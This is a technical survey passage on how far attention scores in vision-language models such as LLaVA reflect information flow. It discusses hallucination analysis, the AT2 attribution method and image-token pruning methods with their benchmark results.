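Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, measured differences between tasks without relying on attention scores. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, they averaged the vectors at the image positions and those at the question positions, and estimated what each average reveals about the answer. They divided the information into four parts:

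$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

*X<sub>V</sub>* is the average for the picture, *X<sub>L</sub>* is the average for the question, and *Y* is the answer. *R* is information that both contain, *U<sub>V</sub>* is information that only the picture positions contain, *U<sub>L</sub>* is information that only the question positions contain, and *S* is information that appears only when you combine the two.

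Across six types of GQA question, *U<sub>V</sub>* was highest in early layers and then declined. In the final layer, *U<sub>L</sub>* accounted for about 82% of the total, *U<sub>V</sub>* for about 6%, and *S* for less than 2%. The measure classifies information by the positions that hold it at a given layer, not by where it came from. By the final layer, the question positions also hold content from the picture, so the result doesn't establish that 82% of the answer came from the wording of the question.

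The overall pattern was almost the same in both models, but the amounts varied with the task. Wu, Zhang and Zhou also blocked attention from the picture to the question, which increased *U<sub>V</sub>*. The increase was largest for questions that depend most on vision and smallest for those where the picture and the question already shared much of the information.

Part of that increase follows from the causal mask. The picture comes before the question, so the block doesn't change the vectors at the image positions. The information those vectors carry about a fixed answer, *R* + *U<sub>V</sub>*, also stays the same, so any of it that stops being shared becomes unique to the picture. The differences between tasks are better evidence than the direction of the change. The measure also averages 576 image positions and compresses the result, so it could miss a small object that decides the answer.

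### Low image attention and hallucination

A low average share of attention to the picture can't establish that a model hallucinated because it attended too little to the picture, though this is a common explanation. The same pattern occurs when models answer correctly. All the GQA answers that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues studied were correct, and most depended very little on a direct connection from the picture to the last position. Reading visual content from text positions is also normal, so the reliance on anchor tokens that TAME is meant to reduce isn't in itself a sign of error.

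The fruit experiment shows that losing access to the picture can cause similar errors. A model that answers "banana" for a strawberry without access to the picture is relying on patterns learned in training. But the researchers imposed that loss, so the experiment doesn't establish whether naturally low attention causes hallucinations. Testing that requires comparing attention to the image for hallucinated and correct words at similar points in a response, excluding visual sinks.

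Increasing attention to the picture is a more direct test, and its effect depends on the timing. Gupta and colleagues gave models a picture and a caption that disagreed about where an object was or which way it faced, and prompted the models for both versions. They increased attention either to the picture throughout the response or to the relevant source only when the model began generating that source's version.

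| Model | Both versions right, no change | More attention to the picture throughout | More attention to the relevant source at the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 21.3% | 8.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 28.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% |

For LLaVA-OneVision 7B, they multiplied the image's share of attention by about 11, which would raise a share of 2% to 22%. Before this change, the model attended mainly to the caption even when describing the picture, so low image attention at that word was a plausible cause of its errors. Constant extra attention to the image also reduced the model's accuracy on the picture's version, from 24.3% to 15.1%. The problem in this model was therefore when it attended to the image, which an average over the response would miss.

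Kim and colleagues' results are a reason to choose heads by their measured effect on the output, as AIR does, rather than by how much attention they give the image.

A researcher could investigate a hallucinated word by blocking all text positions from attending to the image and measuring how the word's probability changes. Suppose the model wrongly outputs "car" with a probability of 0.6. If the probability stays at 0.6 after blocking, the word probably came from the text and associations the model learned in training. If it rises to 0.8, the image was making "car" less likely, but not enough to prevent the error, and more attention to the image at that word might correct it. If it falls to 0.2, something in the image was making "car" more likely, perhaps a van that the visual encoder represented badly. More attention to the image could then make the hallucination more likely, even if the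 original attention score was low.

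## When are attention scores a good enough guide?

Attention scores can predict quite well which parts of a prompt an answer depends on, if someone first uses interventions to find which heads or layers to read. Two practical uses of the scores can test this: tracing an answer back to its source text, and speeding up multimodal models by discarding the image tokens that get the least attention.

### Learning which heads to trust

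When a model answers a question about a long document, a user may want to know which sentences it relied on. One direct method is to remove random sets of sentences, record the answer's probability each time, and fit a linear model to score each sentence. This takes dozens of extra runs for each new prompt. Averaging the attention scores over all heads takes almost no extra computation, but it works well for some models and very badly for others.

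Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the expensive method to improve the cheap one. Their method, AT2, learns one weight θ for each head of a model and reuses these weights on new prompts. A source, which can be a sentence or a single token, gets the score

$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a^{\ell h}_s$$

where *a* is the attention that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. The procedure is:

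1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's own answers.
2. For each prompt, mask every source with a probability of one half, in all layers and heads, and record the probability of the answer. Repeat this 32 times.
3. For each masked version, add up the scores τ of the sources that remain.
4. Adjust the weights until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.
5. For a new prompt, compute τ from the attention scores without masking anything.

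An invented example with two heads and three sentences shows what the weights do.

| Sentence | Attention in head 1 | Attention in head 2 | Average | Score with weights 5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Averaging attention scores across the heads makes token C look most important. If removing token A changes the answer and removing C doesn't, training raises the weight of head 1 relative to head 2, and A then ranks first.

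Masking random sets of sources also works better than removing one source at a time when a fact is repeated. In the Lima example, removing either mention alone has no effect, but a linear model fitted to all four combinations of present and missing mentions gives each mention a score of 0.4.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They also used it to trace answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B to steps in its reasoning. One test measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after they removed the five highest-scoring sources. The other correlated the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 performed about as well as the direct method with many runs, and consistently better than average attention or gradients. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did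 poorly. Weights learned from general instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, explaining an answer from Llama 3.1 8B takes less than half as long as one forward pass. The direct method needs at least 32 passes per prompt for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less total compute after about 2,000 prompts.

AT2 predicts the effect of masking because it was trained on masking, and the tests use masking too. Because it has only one weight per head, it can't correct for a single token with an unusually short value vector. That matters less here because the sources come from the document and usually don't include the first token of the prompt, which is the most common attention sink. A large weight also doesn't prove that a head carries the information. If two heads attend to the same tokens, training can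 divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing the predictions.

The same procedure would give token propagation probability a fairer test than a plain average over heads. A researcher could replace each attention score with 1 if the token is active and 0 otherwise, then learn one weight per head in the same way.

### Heads that copy

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini describes an American football match and lists three field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the match report, while two other heads attended mostly to unrelated text. The layer 19 head behaves like what earlier work called a retrieval head, which copies information directly from the context.

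If a head like this reliably turns the value vector at "27" into a higher probability of "27", its attention score is a reasonable estimate of how much the head raises that probability. This may explain why a single attention score did fairly well in Jin and colleagues' lookup tasks.

Many answers require more than copying, though. The question in the football example asked for the *shortest* field goal. A head that attends to "21" as the model writes "21" shows where the number came from, but the model also had to compare 21 with 25 and 27, possibly in other heads and earlier layers. Retrieval heads are therefore better for finding the source of a quotation than for explaining how the model reached a conclusion.

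### Discarding image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 uses most of its computation to process its 576 image tokens. If attention scores rank tokens by influence, discarding the lowest-scoring ones should reduce accuracy only slightly. FastV, a 2024 method, discards the image tokens that receive the least attention on average, after the second layer of the language model.

Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FlowCut*, compared it with methods that select tokens inside the visual encoder. The encoder has a summary token, CLS, that gathers information from the whole image. VisionZip keeps the image tokens that CLS attends to most and merges some of the others. FlowCut adds a token's share of attention from CLS to its similarity to CLS, then multiplies the sum by the length of the token's value vector. It also averages these scores with those from earlier layers. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's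 original performance that remained, averaged over up to twelve benchmarks.

| Image tokens discarded | FastV | VisionZip | FlowCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 89.4% | 98.5% | 100.2% |
| 78% | 85.9% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| 89% | 77.5% | 94.4% | 96.0% |

FlowCut's advantage comes partly from combining attention across layers and partly from using signals other than attention. With 78% of the tokens discarded, selecting by attention in one encoder layer scored 54.9 on GQA, compared with 61.9 for the full set. Adding similarity and value vectors raised the score to 57.3, while combining attention from several layers raised it to 57.6. The complete method reached 58.5.

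The highest attention scores often belong to tokens with nearly the same content. *When Attention Collapses* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores vary among tokens with similar vectors, compared with how much they vary across the whole image. In the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, similar tokens received increasingly similar scores. Selecting the highest-scoring tokens can therefore keep many copies of one detail and lose another completely.

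Attention scores can also mislead because they vary with a token's position. Luan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, averaged attention over 1,000 pictures and found that it was highest near the end of the image sequence, at the bottom of the picture. The pattern was almost the same for captioning and for reading text in pictures. Their pruning method lowers a token's score if the token is close to and similar to one already chosen. At the same high pruning ratio, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.0 on GQA with their method and 51.0 with FastV.

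Wang and colleagues' method, STS, first picks tokens whose vectors are far apart, without using attention. It then uses attention from the last text token in layer 16 to keep a third of them. The next table shows results on POPE, the object-checking benchmark, at the smallest token budget.

| Selection | POPE score |
|---|---|
| All image tokens | 85.9 |
| Attention in the language model (FastV) | 38.0 |
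| Attention from CLS (FasterVLM) | 73.0 |
| Vectors far apart (STS, first stage) | 82.0 |
| Vectors far apart, then attention in layer 16 (STS) | 85.4 |

Attention did badly as the only criterion, but it improved the result once the first stage had removed most of the near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues name two different models for this comparison, but the score with all tokens is the one they report for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

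In *LearnPruner*, Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation tool to find the foreground of each picture, then chose foreground tokens at random. This worked about as well as choosing tokens from the whole picture by attention from CLS. The baseline isn't purely random, since the segmentation tool had already located the objects. But if CLS reliably attended to the most useful tokens, choosing by its attention should have done better than choosing foreground tokens at random.

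### Why a successful cut is weak evidence about flow

Image tokens are so redundant that many different selections work. Suppose an object covers 40 of an image's 576 patches, and any one of those 40 is enough to recognize it. A random choice of 58 patches, about a tenth of the image, includes at least one of the 40 about 99% of the time. If the object covers only two patches, the chance falls to 19%. Questions about small details are therefore a much better test of a token ranking than questions about large objects.

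FlowCut's results also show that a token selection can succeed without depending on the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, FlowCut discards tokens inside the encoder, before the language model combines the picture with the question. It keeps the same tokens whatever the user asks, so its success can't come from identifying which tokens influence a particular answer.

Percentages of the original score can make a selection of image tokens look better than it is, because a model can answer many questions without the picture. Luan and colleagues include VTW, which drops all image tokens at a chosen layer, here the fifth. With VTW, LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored 39.5 on GQA, against 61.9 normally. FastV scored 51.0, which is 82% of the original, but this preserves only about half of the 22.4 points that depend on having image tokens after that layer. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about photographs,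 VTW scored 50.3 and the full model 54.2, so even a poor selection would seem to preserve almost all of the original score.

A failed selection is also weak evidence against attention scores. If the 30 highest-scoring tokens all show a dog and the next few show a ball, keeping only those 30 loses the ball, even if the scores rank each token's influence correctly. Claims about information flow are usually about what each token contributed, but pruning tests whether the kept tokens are sufficient as a set.

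### Early layers and middle layers

Blocking high-scoring and low-scoring tokens separately is a more direct test. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, did this in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Layers | Image tokens blocked | GQA score before | GQA score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10% with the most attention | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| 9–15 | 10% with the most attention | 61.95 | 54.09 |
| 9–15 | 10% with the least attention | 61.95 | 61.93 |

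In layers 9–15, attention scores clearly separated tokens that mattered from tokens that didn't. In the first two layers, even the highest-scoring tokens made no difference, and the same image regions received the most attention whatever the question was.

Blocking the *whole* picture in the first two layers lowered the score to 57.41. But when Fan and colleagues moved all of the picture's attention to a single image token, the score stayed between 61.55 and 61.98 for each of the four tokens they tried. These layers seem to require somewhere to put the attention weight, as with an attention sink, rather than the content of the picture. This could explain part of the large early drop that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues measured by masking the picture. In the middle layers, moving the attention to one token gave a score of 49.42, lower than the 51.73 from blocking the picture, so the content itself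 mattered there.

Takezoe and colleagues found a similar pattern. They recorded attention in a complete run, then used the scores from one layer to discard 90% of the image tokens at layer 2 of a second run. Attention from the text worked best. Its scores from layer 8 onwards preserved over 95% of the original performance, but they became much less reliable in the deep layers. Including attention from other image tokens made the selection worse, probably because that attention depends more on position.

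In the middle layers, text attention can match a trained scorer at choosing which image tokens to discard. Takezoe and colleagues discarded some image tokens after the encoder, then compared two ways of discarding more inside the language model. One used text attention in layer 12, and the other used a trained scorer that combined attention with the tokens' vectors. Both preserved 96.9% of the original performance with an average of 64 image tokens left.

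### Measuring what a token adds to one layer

VisiPruner replaces attention scores with a quick intervention. At the last position of the prompt, it sets one image token's attention score to zero in every head of a layer, without rescaling the others. It then compares the attention output before (*o*) and after (*o*′) in direction and length:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{o\cdot o'}{\lVert o\rVert\,\lVert o'\rVert}\qquad\qquad \text{distance}=\lVert o-o'\rVert$$

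In "the cat slept", the output is (0.58, 1.82). Removing the contribution of "cat" leaves (0.58, 0.49), which has a similarity of 0.85 to the original output and a distance of 1.33 from it. Removing the contribution of "the" instead leaves (0.49, 1.82), with a similarity of 0.999 and a distance of 0.09.

Since the other scores don't change, *o* − *o*′ in each head is the token's value vector multiplied by its attention score. The distance is therefore Kobayashi and colleagues' measure without the output projection. Computing it doesn't require running the model again, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the contribution.

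VisiPruner finds the first layer in which removing some image token lowers the similarity below 0.995, turning the output by more than about 6 degrees. It then discards every image token with a distance below 0.2. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left an average of 10.3 of the 576 tokens and lowered the GQA score by 0.7 points. Fan and colleagues compared this method with keeping the ten tokens that received the most attention in layer 16.

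| Selection | POPE | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 85.9 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 31.2 |
| Attention from the last text token | 85.9 | 60.3 | 57.1 | 25.4 |
| Attention from the instruction | 85.9 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Attention from image tokens | 85.9 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 20.9 |
| Change in the attention output | 86.1 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 31.9 |

The last text token's attention was almost as good a guide as VisiPruner's measure on the first three benchmarks. It did much worse on MM-Vet, which requires longer answers. Value vectors may not explain the whole gap, because VisiPruner also adapts the layer and the number of tokens to each prompt, while the attention methods always kept ten tokens.

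### Calibrating scores for a new model

Attention scores worked best when heads were weighted by how well they predicted the effects of interventions, or when the scores came from text attention in middle layers, where blocking high-scoring tokens changed the answers. The same weights or layers won't necessarily work for another model. AT2 learns separate weights for each model, and Fan and colleagues found that blocking the picture makes little difference over a longer range of early layers in the smaller MobileVLM.

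To find layers where attention scores are a useful guide, a researcher can block the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens in one window of layers, then the lowest-scoring tenth, and compare the effects on the model's answers over a few hundred prompts. If the effects are the same, the scores in that window don't show which tokens influence the answers. If the effects clearly differ, the researcher can use the scores to choose which tokens to test individually.
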